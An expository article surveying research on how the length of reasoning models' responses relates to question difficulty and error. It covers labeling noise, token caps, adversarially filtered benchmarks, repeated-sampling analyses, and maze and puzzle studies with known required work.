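If the models were identical, the difference between their counts of easy questions, out of 7,500, would have a standard deviation of at most 61. The actual difference is about thirty times that, so the models' true success rates certainly differ.

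Small improvements over R1-Distill on many questions could explain DeepScaleR's 1,865 additional easy labels. Raising a true success rate from 0.93 to 0.99 raises the chance of an easy label from 48% to 90%, so an improvement of that size on about 4,400 questions would be enough. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reran many models under one setup and found that DeepScaleR got 87.8% of MATH500 right and R1-Distill 84.9%. DeepScaleR was the only model trained from R1-Distill by reinforcement learning that improved robustly across the paper's benchmarks. These results fit a broad gain in consistency better than a large set of newly solvable questions.

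Labeling noise is therefore a poor explanation for DeepScaleR's whole advantage set, but a better one for R1-Distill's. R1-Distill is the weaker model overall, so when it gets ten out of ten on a question and DeepScaleR doesn't, luck is a more likely reason than in the reverse case. This makes the 35% increase on R1-Distill's MATH set weaker evidence than DeepScaleR's 68%.

The lopsided counts show that R1-Distill fails more often on many questions, but not why. It could fail because the questions take more work or because it makes mistakes in text that it didn't need.

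### How the token cap turns length into a label

In the reversed example, extra text led to mistakes, but a token cap can also cause a long response to be marked wrong when its reasoning contains no mistake. If a model needs 9,000 tokens to answer a question and the cap is 8,000, all ten responses may be cut off before the answer. The question then gets the label "hard", although the model might have solved it every time with a higher cap.

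The cap also affects the label "easy". If 7% of a model's responses to a question run over the cap, its success rate on that question is at most 0.93, even if every completed response is correct. The question then has at most an even chance of being labeled easy.

On the MATH questions that only R1-Distill always failed, its responses averaged 7,387 tokens under a cap of about 8,000. Su and colleagues say that long responses can fail by reaching the cap, but they don't report how many did so here. If the completed responses averaged between 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, then between 63% and 85% of all responses reached the cap (taking it as either 8,000 or 8,192 tokens). Even if the completed responses averaged something else, an overall average this high would be hard to reach without many cut-off responses.

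DeepScaleR averaged 6,646 tokens on the same questions and answered each correctly at least once. Its early training rewarded it for finishing within a token limit similar to this test's, so some of its advantage on these questions may come from its shorter responses.

Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the cap for DeepScaleR, R1-Distill and the 7-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill on three mathematics benchmarks. Tight caps lowered scores by amounts that depended on the model and the benchmark, so a cap can change how two models compare.

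The cap only partly explains long wrong answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared the lengths of right and wrong responses on six benchmarks, under a cap of 32,768 tokens. Responses close to the cap were almost always wrong, but even among completed responses, longer ones were more likely to be wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. The trend appeared in models trained on worked solutions and, more strongly, in models trained by reinforcement learning.

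This is good evidence that length and error would still be linked without a cap. It doesn't show the direction of causation, because the comparison pools responses to many questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend length as a practical way to spot answers that are probably wrong, and the cause doesn't matter for that purpose.

### Benchmarks that keep the questions models fail

Benchmark designers often deliberately choose questions that models get wrong, because they want a test that is difficult for current models. This selection puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage, much as the labels can make one of two identical models appear better than the other.

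An early example is the ARC Challenge set from *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018). Clark, Cowhey and colleagues ran two simple programs on 7,787 multiple-choice science questions written for school exams. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that matched the question and an answer option. The other chose the option whose words most often appeared near the question's words. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge set, and the remaining 5,197 became the Easy set.

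The filter greatly changed the scores of the programs that defined it. The table's last column combines the two test scores, weighted by the number of questions in each set. DGEM is a neural network that judges whether one sentence supports another, and TableILP reasons over tables of science facts.

| System | Challenge | Easy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word association (used as filter) | 2.0% | 77.8% | 52.8% |
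| Text search (used as filter) | 1.0% | 74.5% | 50.2% |
| Text search with another text collection | 20.3% | 62.6% | 48.6% |
| DGEM | 27.1% | 59.0% | 48.4% |
| TableILP | 27.0% | 36.2% | 33.1% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Of the nine systems that Clark and colleagues tested, the two used to filter the questions score highest on the full question set but lowest on the Challenge set, where they fall far below guessing. TableILP scores lowest overall but second highest on the Challenge set, although the differences among the systems not used in the filter are too small to be reliable.

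The second and third rows use the same search method, but changing the text collection raises the Challenge score from 1% to 20%. Most of the original program's failure was therefore specific to using that method with that collection. The 20% is still slightly below the score expected from guessing, which Clark and colleagues attribute to similarities between the two collections. They don't present the programs' own Challenge scores as a fair measure, and they define "hard" questions only as those both programs fail. School grade hardly distinguishes the two sets. Eighth-grade questions, for example, make up 41.4% of the Challenge set and 41.2% of the Easy set.

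In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined whether the disadvantage extends to models that merely resemble the filter. They used an algorithm called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions and removes the questions that the classifiers usually get right. They filtered four language-understanding datasets with each of 18 models, then tested all 18 models on the questions that remained.

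Stronger filtering models left questions that were harder for all the tested models. On the MNLI dataset, for example, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered the questions. But the ranking of the models depended on which model did the filtering. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose. The weakest models didn't fall because they were already at the bottom. The filter and the tested model were fine-tuned separately, so sharing a pretrained model was enough to lower the tested model's rank.

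Phang and colleagues suggest that luck explains some of the changes in ranking. When filtering lowers every model's accuracy toward chance, a few lucky answers can change the order. But luck would move models up as well as down, so it doesn't explain why a model so consistently drops in rank on questions filtered by a related model.

They also found that, on the two datasets with several human labels per question, stronger filters left questions on which people agreed less. These questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. A question with a wrong answer key is especially likely to pass a failure filter, because a model that answers it correctly will be marked wrong.

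The same two problems affect *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a much more demanding benchmark of expert-level questions that leading models of the time had failed. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 screened every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also screened those without images. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. About 13,000 questions passed from more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers reduced these to a public set of 2,500.

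The filtering models scored above zero on the exact-answer questions, so failing the filter did not always mean that a model couldn't answer. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these nonzero scores to noise in the models' answers and warn against reading much into small changes near zero. A model that solves an exact-answer question one time in ten will usually fail a single attempt, and the question may then enter the benchmark as one that the model can't answer.

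It is harder to say whether the filter changed the ranking. On the questions without images, the two highest-scoring models, o3-mini (13.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (8.5%), weren't used in the screening, while o1 (7.8%) was. This is consistent with the filter lowering the scores of the models used in it, but o3-mini may simply have been better. Grok 2, which also wasn't used in the screening, scored only 3.2%, below three of the models that were. Measuring the filter's effect on the ranking would require scores on the same kind of questions before filtering.

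Errors in the answer key are a concern here too. Reviewers didn't have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After later audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with the given answer on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health.

Some newer work tests models other than those used to filter the questions. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, had experts write 607 mathematics problems and rejected or revised those on which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2 Thinking didn't fail. They then gave the problems to five other models, five times each. GPT 5 failed on 42% of its attempts, and the other four models on between 68% and 86%. Two of the five, GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, come from the same families as the models used for filtering. The filtering may have made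 the problems harder for those families, but GPT 5 still failed much less often than the other four models.

Cabrera and colleagues also compared failure with the length of the solution that the problem's author had written. Problems with longer solutions tended to have higher failure rates, with a rank correlation of 0.32. The models never saw these solutions, so the models' wordiness couldn't have made them longer. This gives the difficulty explanation some support, though the correlation is modest and an author's style also affects solution length.

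The same algebra applies to their analysis of disagreement between models as to the advantage sets. If $\mu$ is the average failure rate on a problem, the variance between models can't exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$, so models can disagree strongly only about problems of medium difficulty. Any set defined by disagreement will therefore tend to have a different average difficulty from a set defined by agreement, whatever the reason for the disagreement.

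### Better ways to build the comparison

The simplest improvement is to label the questions with one batch of answers and measure length and accuracy with another. The answers that put a question into a set then don't affect its measured response length. New answers also show whether an advantage is real. In the example of the identical models, both would get about 95% right on either "advantage" set, so the advantage would disappear. The average length would still be higher on those sets, because a new batch doesn't change which questions are in them.

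The labels can instead come from models outside the comparison. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring a filtered dataset's difficulty with the models used to filter it. A lucky batch of answers from one of the compared models then no longer determines how a question is labeled. The outside models should be unrelated to the compared ones, because the penalty carried over between related models. Even unrelated models may have learned similar habits from similar training data, and pooling results from many models reduces the noise in individual labels but does not remove a habit that all the models share.

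Researchers can also replace the three labels with success rates. A question with nine right answers out of ten then counts as slightly different from one with ten, whereas the easy label would have put them in different categories. The rate is still noisy, with a standard error of about nine percentage points for ten answers and a true success rate of 0.9, but a small error in the rate now has a small effect. Cabrera and colleagues suggest going further and modeling the number of failures directly, with separate terms for the model and the problem.

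If a study needs the chance of a perfect batch, it can estimate that chance without relying on a single batch. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a standard method for a related quantity, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It draws a larger number of answers, $n$, and averages over every possible selection of $k$ from them. The same counting gives the chance that all $k$ succeed:

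$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $c$ is the number of right answers among the $n$. With 30 right answers out of 32, the estimated chance of ten out of ten is 47%. A study that drew only ten answers would have called the question either easy or medium and given no sign that it was close to an even bet.

The remedy for the token cap is to raise it and report how often each model reaches it on each set. The grader can then record right, wrong and unfinished answers separately, so that a question doesn't count as beyond a model's ability merely because the response hit the cap. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend a cap high enough to avoid cutting responses off early. Su and colleagues used a 32,000-token cap to test their retrained models, but not to label the questions. Relabeling the questions with that cap would show how many of the 889 MATH questions that were hard for R1-Distill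 stay hard.

None of these changes would establish the direction of causation. In the reversed example, the models would again write 2,000 tokens on the 200 questions and get 90% of them right in a new batch. Outside models with the same tendency would give matching results, finer success rates would record the same 90%, and a higher cap would not affect responses that were far below the old one. The two versions predict different results only when the amount of text changes while the question stays the same, or when the experimenter knows in advance how much work a question requires.

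## Many answers to the same question

Researchers can ask one model the same question many times and check whether its longer answers are wrong more often. Because the question doesn't change, its difficulty can't explain why some answers are right and others are wrong.

Su and colleagues go too far in saying that this measures the effect of length "while holding all other factors to be constant", because the attempts differ in more than length. A model may make a mistake near the start and then write thousands of tokens trying to make sense of the results. It may also choose an awkward method, the problem that Wang and Reid raised. In both cases the long answers would be wrong more often even if extra text did no harm.

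### The shortest and longest of twenty answers

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, asked four open models each question 20 times. They used 30 problems from each of three mathematics contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February 2025 HMMT) and the 198 multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond. They counted only reasoning tokens. They left out answers whose reasoning hadn't finished within 32,768 tokens, because those often loop, so the token cap can't have made the long answers wrong.

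The comparison covers three answers to each question: the one with the shortest reasoning, the one with the longest, and a random one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers of each kind for two of the models. LN-Super-49B is a reasoning model that Nvidia built from Meta's Llama 3.3, and R1-670B is a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Test | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
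| LN-Super-49B | AIME 2024 | 76.7 | 58.8 | 33.3 |
| LN-Super-49B | AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 51.3 | 30.0 |
| LN-Super-49B | HMMT | 46.7 | 33.0 | 23.3 |
| LN-Super-49B | GPQA Diamond | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-670B | AIME 2024 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 70.0 |
| R1-670B | AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 66.7 |
| R1-670B | HMMT | 83.3 | 68.2 | 40.0 |
| R1-670B | GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

Across the four models and four tests, the longest answer did worse than a random one in all 16 combinations, while the shortest did better than a random one in only 12. The data therefore support avoiding the longest answer more strongly than they support picking the shortest. R1-670B gained 15 points from picking the shortest answer on HMMT but almost nothing on the other tests. QwQ-32B did worse with its shortest answers on AIME 2025 than with random ones (66.7% against 72.3%), though the difference is fewer than two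 problems, since each is worth 3.3 points.

"Short" here means short compared with the same model's other answers to the same question. R1-670B's shortest answers to the contest problems averaged 12,750 tokens, slightly more than answers chosen at random from LN-Super-49B. R1-670B's shortest answers were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the LN-Super-49B answers.

Hassid and colleagues based a method on the finding. They run several attempts in parallel, stop once the first few finish, and take a majority vote among those. This can save time regardless of why long answers fail.

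### More text on harder questions, less in right answers

Hassid and colleagues also sorted the questions into thirds by each model's success rate. These are the average lengths, in thousands of tokens, for R1-32B, a model that DeepSeek trained on R1's responses:

| Test | Answers | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | Right | 4.9 | 10.9 | 14.4 |
| Contests | Wrong | 13.7 | 17.3 | 15.8 |
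| Contests | All | 5.3 | 13.3 | 15.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Right | 3.4 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Wrong | none | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 3.4 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

R1-32B writes about three times as much on its hardest third of the contest problems as on its easiest third. But within each third, its right answers are shorter than its wrong ones, by 8,800 tokens on the easiest third and 1,400 on the hardest.

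There is no such gap on the hardest third of GPQA Diamond. R1-32B, LN-Super-49B and QwQ-32B all wrote slightly more when they were right, and R1-670B averaged 17,900 tokens either way. Guessing may be the reason, since some right answers to multiple-choice questions beyond a model's ability will be lucky guesses, which should take about as long as wrong guesses.

Each model has its own thirds, based on the same 20 answers whose lengths the table reports. As with the easy and hard labels, a model that writes too much on certain questions could therefore show the same rise in length. Hassid and colleagues conclude that harder questions require longer thinking. That may be true, but the conclusion still rests on comparing different questions, even with 20 answers to each.

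Even within a third, the gap in length between right and wrong answers is partly due to differences between the questions. Success rates vary within each third, and more of the right answers come from questions with higher rates.

### Subtracting each question's average

Feng and colleagues remove the differences between questions by collecting 16 answers to each question from ten models. They used GPQA Diamond and 300 problems from HARP, a collection of U.S. competition mathematics, taking 50 from each of HARP's six levels of difficulty for people.

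Let $\ell_{qi}$ be the length of answer $i$ to question $q$, and let $c_{qi}$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. From each value they subtract the average for the question:

$$\tilde{\ell}_{qi} = \ell_{qi} - \bar{\ell}_q, \qquad \tilde{c}_{qi} = c_{qi} - \bar{c}_q$$

They then correlate the two sets of differences. An invented example with two questions and four answers to each shows what this does:

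| Question | Length | Right? | Length minus average | Correctness minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | yes | −1,000 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 2,000 | yes | 0 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 2,000 | no | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 3,000 | yes | +1,000 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 7,000 | no | −1,000 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 8,000 | yes | 0 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 8,000 | no | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 9,000 | no | +1,000 | −0.25 |

Before the subtraction, the correlation between length and correctness is −0.49. Afterward it is zero, because the longer answers to a question are correct as often as the shorter ones. All of the original correlation comes from question 2 having longer answers and fewer correct ones.

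Now suppose the wrong answer to question 1 is the 3,000-token one and the right answer to question 2 is the 7,000-token one. The average answer length and success rate for each question stay the same, but the correlation after subtraction becomes −0.82.

If a model gets a question right every time or wrong every time, the last column contains only zeros, so Feng and colleagues drop such questions. Of the rest, the questions that the model gets right about half the time have the most weight. A question with 8 right answers out of 16 contributes about four times as much variation in correctness as one with 15 right.

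After each question's averages were subtracted, longer answers were still less accurate for most of the ten models on both sets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on GPQA Diamond. Its answer length and accuracy were not significantly correlated overall, but they were on the questions that experts rate as hard for graduate students.

On HARP, the link was most consistent on levels 4 to 6, the hardest for people. Results on the easier levels were mixed, and some of the DeepSeek models did better there with longer answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that many routes lead to the right answer on an easy question, so length matters less. The easier levels also provide less data, because models often get those questions right all 16 times. So few usable answers remained on level 1 that Feng and colleagues left it out.

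People assigned these levels, so unlike the thirds that Hassid and colleagues used, they have the advantage of not depending on the models' own answers. But Feng and colleagues drew the 16 answers at four different temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.0, for every model except Claude. Temperature can change both length and accuracy, so it may explain part of the correlation. It probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, because Hassid and colleagues used a single temperature and also found that the longest answers did worst.

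Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, collected 100 answers per question from reasoning models. For each question, they computed the difference in length between right and wrong answers, then averaged these differences across questions. Right answers were shorter, most clearly on AIME problems and on the hardest level of MATH. Models without special training in reasoning showed little difference, apart from Llama-3.1-8B on AIME. So the pattern seems specific to models that write long chains of reasoning.

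### Questions that a model solves some of the time

Su and colleagues ranked each question's ten answers by length and computed the accuracy at each rank. Every rank contains one answer to every question, so the ranks can't differ in question difficulty. On MATH, accuracy was highest for DeepScaleR's shortest answers and R1-Distill's second-shortest. On GSM8K, it was highest for DeepScaleR's second-shortest answers and R1-Distill's fourth-shortest. R1-Distill's answers on GSM8K are already short, so the shortest ones may leave out necessary steps.

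The shortest of the ten answers was right on more than 60% of the questions in every combination of model and dataset, and on more than 80% for DeepScaleR. Su and colleagues suspect that longer answers add errors to reasoning that could have stopped earlier. In support, they note that on about 10% of the questions R1-Distill's second-longest answer is right and its longest is wrong. But these are separate attempts, so the longest may never have contained the right answer. Some of the longest will also have hit the token cap.

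In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect varies with success rate. They drew 64 answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH500 from three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They measured how many standard deviations each answer's length was from the mean length of the model's correct answers to the same question. If those correct answers average 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, a 4,000-token answer scores +2.

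On questions with success rates between 25% and 75%, accuracy clearly varied with answer length. It was highest for answers about as long as the average right answer, or slightly shorter, and fell for answers shorter or longer than that. Wrong answers must therefore vary more in length than right ones, with some too short and others too long. On questions with success rates above 75% or below 25%, accuracy barely changed with length. Results for models from two other families were broadly similar but less uniform.

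Much of the flatness on easy questions arises because the models got most of them right every time. Depending on the model and dataset, between 72% and 94% of easy questions had 64 correct answers out of 64, so they couldn't show any effect of length on accuracy. The hard questions are more informative because accuracy had little room to fall but plenty of room to rise, and longer answers still did no better. This is evidence against the idea that models fail hard questions mainly because they stop too early, at least within the range of lengths they produce on their own.

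The results of He and colleagues may be consistent with those of Feng and colleagues, even though Feng and colleagues found the strongest link on the hardest levels. Those levels describe difficulty for people. A capable model solves most questions on the easy levels every time and those on the hard levels some of the time, so levels 4 to 6 may contain many of its partially solved questions.

He and colleagues also trained the smallest model with a reward for right answers minus a penalty for length. On questions it had solved between 25% and 50% of the time, many of its answers became both shorter and more accurate. This comes closer to testing whether shortening answers makes them more accurate, because the training changed their length. However, the reward also favored right answers, which could have raised accuracy on its own.

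### Long because it went wrong

In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether early mistakes explain the long wrong answers. They gave AIME 2025 problems to DeepScaleR, one of their two models, and collected 128 answers per problem. Longer answers were again less accurate within individual problems. They read answers of different lengths to the same problem and found that the long ones typically contained a serious mistake near the start, such as a wrong approach.

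They then cut wrong answers off at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and had the model continue from each point. For most wrong answers, keeping even the first 20% made success much less likely than starting again from the question. On this evidence, most of the text in a long wrong answer comes after the model's chance of success has already dropped, so that text can't have caused the drop.

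*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut Qwen3-4B's failed answers to AIME 2026 problems in the same way, at ten points. In the examples it presents, the model usually succeeded when it continued from the early cuts. At some later point, not always a fifth of the way through, the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that after such a drop, a model that has committed to a false assumption usually defends it instead of revising it. In one geometry problem, the model assumed without justification that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle. It reached the right answer after the researchers deleted its reasoning from that assumption onward and restarted the model from there.

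In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) started with correct reasoning by nine models on questions that all nine could solve. At set points they inserted a wrong step, a false fact, random characters or an unrelated Wikipedia passage, then let the model continue. The models nearly always recovered, but some of these disruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Since the questions stayed the same, disruptions alone can make a response longer.

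In another test, von Recum and colleagues had a second model paraphrase the reasoning so far. The continuations became shorter and less accurate. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which make a response longer but seem to help models catch mistakes.

The extra text may still be harmful. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each response into a diagram of its steps and mark abandoned attempts. The share of steps in those attempts, which they call the failed-step fraction, predicted wrong answers more consistently than length did, and it did so for all ten models on both sets of questions. Choosing the one of 64 answers with the lowest fraction raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random choice.

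This gain shows only that the fraction is a good predictor, because choosing among finished answers doesn't change them, though Feng and colleagues count it as causal evidence. Their editing experiment does test cause. They took 240 wrong answers to HARP problems, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They cut each off just after an abandoned attempt and had the model continue eight times from each of three versions of the text. One version kept the attempt, another replaced it with a short summary, and the last deleted it. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

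| Model | Abandoned attempt | Kept | Summarized | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7 | 22.6 | 23.8 |
| GPT oss 120B | First | 28.1 | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT oss 120B | Last | 16.5 | 25.2 | 27.3 |

Deleting the failed attempt helped in every case, so failed work does harm even after the model has given up on it. Replacing the attempt with a summary recovered most of the gain in three of the four rows, which could mean that the harm comes from the attempt's length or from its details. In the remaining row, the first attempt by GPT oss 120B, the summary helped very little, so a brief reminder of the failed idea seems to have done nearly as much harm as the full text. Feng and colleagues didn't try deleting the same amount of successful work or adding harmless text, either of which would show how much length matters by itself.

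Length and error therefore seem to increase each other. A mistake leads the model to write more, and the text left over from the mistake makes a right answer less likely. Surprisingly, Feng and colleagues found almost no relation between how early the first abandoned attempt came and whether the final answer was right. This needn't contradict Wang, Xu and colleagues, because the early mistakes that ruin an answer may be ones the model never detects, and so they don't lead it to abandon the attempt.

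### Why repeated answers can't rank two questions

When a model answers the same question many times, its unusually long answers are more likely to be wrong, at least on questions it sometimes gets right. Difficulty can't explain this, because the question is the same each time, so difficulty isn't the only source of the link between length and error. But the finding doesn't help us decide which of two questions is harder.

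In the invented example above, question 2's answers are four times as long as question 1's, and its success rate is 25% instead of 75%. After the subtraction, both questions average zero in both columns, so someone who saw only those columns couldn't tell which question had the longer answers or which one the model failed more often. Adding 10,000 tokens to every answer to question 1 would leave the columns unchanged. The subtraction rules out difficulty as an explanation because it removes the differences between the questions in average length and success rate.

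Repeated answers show how far to trust a length comparison based on one answer per question. On the contest problems, R1-32B's shortest answer to a question averaged about 5,800 tokens and its longest about 19,200. This 13,400-token difference is due to chance alone, and it is larger than the 10,400-token difference between the average lengths for its easiest and hardest thirds of the questions.

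If the lengths roughly follow a bell curve, a range of 13,400 tokens among 20 answers implies a standard deviation of about 3,600. If two questions' true average lengths differ by 5,000 tokens and each is answered once, the question with the lower average would get the longer answer about one time in six. With 20 answers to each, the averages would almost never be in the wrong order.

Averaging over many answers therefore gives a reliable estimate of how much a model writes on each question, but not of how much of that text the question requires. To measure that, researchers need questions for which they already know how much work is required.

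## Mazes and puzzles whose required work is known

For some puzzles, researchers can count the steps in a solution before any model tries the puzzle. This measure of difficulty doesn't depend on any model's success, so a lucky batch of answers can't move a puzzle from one difficulty group to another.

The amount of required work still depends on whether one counts the moves in the shortest solution or the operations that a particular algorithm performs, and a model may solve the puzzle in some other way.

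### A model trained to write out a maze search

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues trained a small model to solve mazes of 30 by 30 cells and measured the work each maze required with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of the steps taken to reach it and the estimated steps left to the goal. When it reaches the goal, it has found a shortest path.

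The training data included a written record of this search. The entry "create 17 11 c1 c3" means A* has found the cell at (17, 11), which is one step from the start and an estimated three steps from the goal. A "close" entry means A* has explored a cell. In the paper's example, the search for a four-move path takes 25 entries.

The model has about 380 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* search and solution. Wilson's algorithm generated all the mazes without loops, so only one path connects any two cells. On 1,000 new mazes of this kind, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and the length of its written search visibly correlated with the length of the actual A* search.

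Palod and colleagues then tested the model on 100 grids with nothing between the start and the goal, and it solved five. Its output length had almost no relation to the true search length, and on some of the easiest grids it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The longest possible A* search of these grids takes about 12,000 tokens, because the open area measures 22 by 22 cells, A* explores each cell at most once, each exploration adds at most four neighbors, and each entry takes five tokens. On the grids where the model reached its limit, it had therefore stopped following the algorithm rather than searching thoroughly.

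The paper calls these grids the simplest possible tasks. They are simple for a person, but they can require many A* operations, which is the paper's own measure of work. In the example above, A* explores all eight cells of the rectangle between start and goal, because each lies on some shortest path. If the start and goal were in opposite corners of the open area, A* would explore all 484 cells for the same reason. This doesn't show a link between length and work, since the length of the model's output didn't follow the A* count either. But having several routes helps to explain the failures, because the model had never seen a maze with more than one.

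The remaining tests used 1,000 mazes from each of five generators, including Wilson's. One of the unfamiliar generators turns 30% to 50% of the cells into walls at random and allows loops. On its mazes, the link between output length and true search length disappeared. Palod and colleagues conclude that output length reflects how far a problem is from the training data rather than how much computation it takes. They attribute the match on familiar mazes to approximate recall.

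### What the maze result supports

Familiarity mattered, since the length of the same model's output followed the required work on one kind of maze but not on another. The stronger claim, that length measures distance from the training data, has less support. Palod and colleagues compared kinds of maze but didn't measure how far each maze was from the training set. Lengths also varied widely on the unfamiliar kinds, though similarly unfamiliar mazes should have produced similar lengths if length measured distance.

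Another problem is that the model failed on 95 of the 100 empty grids. The length of a failed imitation is weak evidence of how a model divides its effort among problems it can solve. A plot of only the solved mazes would be a fairer test, but five solved grids are too few to plot usefully.

Large reasoning models are also trained differently from the maze model, which learned to copy one algorithm on one kind of problem. Developers train large models by reinforcement learning on many kinds of problems and reward correct final answers. Palod and colleagues argue that such rewards put no pressure on the reasoning itself, so there is little reason to expect its length to suit the problem. But the rewards do affect length indirectly, because if a problem takes fifty written steps, responses that stop after ten will usually be wrong and earn no reward. There is much less pressure to keep responses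 short, since extra text doesn't reduce the reward unless the developers penalize length. One would therefore expect a large model to write more when a problem requires more steps, and often to write more than necessary.

The results of Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning About Reasoning* fit this expectation. They studied three tasks, including deciding whether a string of digits contains more ones than zeros and whether a path connects two points in a network. Using a simplified mathematical description of language models, in which only a limited amount of information can reach each new token, they proved that the reasoning needed for these tasks must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. When they gave GPT-5.2 inputs of sizes 5 to 101, its reasoning grew roughly in proportion and its accuracy was nearly perfect. On easy tasks, such as finding the largest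 number in a list, it did not write more as the lists grew.

Total response length was less informative than how it grew as the problems got larger. GPT-5.2 could still solve two of the three tasks at the largest size when its internal reasoning was off and the prompt limited its visible reasoning to 200 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens when counting ones at the largest size but was right only about 75% of the time.

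Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, found a similar link in eleven models on tasks whose steps they could count. For each model and task, they looked for the response length with the highest accuracy. This length rose with the number of required steps, with an average correlation of 0.80. It is a better measure of how much text a task needs than average length, because it leaves out text that doesn't improve accuracy.

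By contrast, the earlier paper *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's o1-preview used on block-stacking puzzles did not track the number of positions a search would have to examine. The model may have distributed its tokens poorly across the puzzles, or it may have solved them without that kind of search.

### The same puzzle with unfamiliar names

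Familiarity could still lengthen a large model's responses. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested this more directly in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They wrote 360 planning tasks, such as delivering packages by truck, and made a second version of each in which random strings replaced all the meaningful names. The two versions have the same solutions, so the number of required moves can't explain any difference in a model's responses to them.

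Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536, and solved almost as many of them (231) as of the undisguised ones (245). Some of the extra length may come simply from the random strings, which usually take more tokens to write than ordinary words. The disguised version of a task is less familiar but requires the same moves, so anyone who judged difficulty by length would wrongly conclude that it requires more.

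Accuracy fell much more for older models. DeepSeek-R1 went from 157 solved tasks to 93, and GPT-5 from 205 to 152. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight kinds of task despite the disguise, but it solved only seven fewer tasks across the other four kinds. A strong model can evidently make up for unfamiliarity by writing more, which the small maze model couldn't do.

### Apple's puzzles

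The best-known study of this type is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. It used four puzzles and made each one harder by raising a single number, $N$.

| Puzzle | Task | What $N$ counts | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | $2^N - 1$ |
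| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers on a line | Checkers of each color | $(N+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Actor–agent pairs | Grows roughly in line with $N$ |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Blocks | Grows roughly in line with $N$ |

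The study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, the smaller DeepSeek model R1-32B, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and any legal route to the goal counted as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest.

Accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzle size $N$ grew. Reasoning length rose at first but began to fall near the size at which a model stopped succeeding, although most responses were far below the token limit. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues see this drop as a fundamental limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

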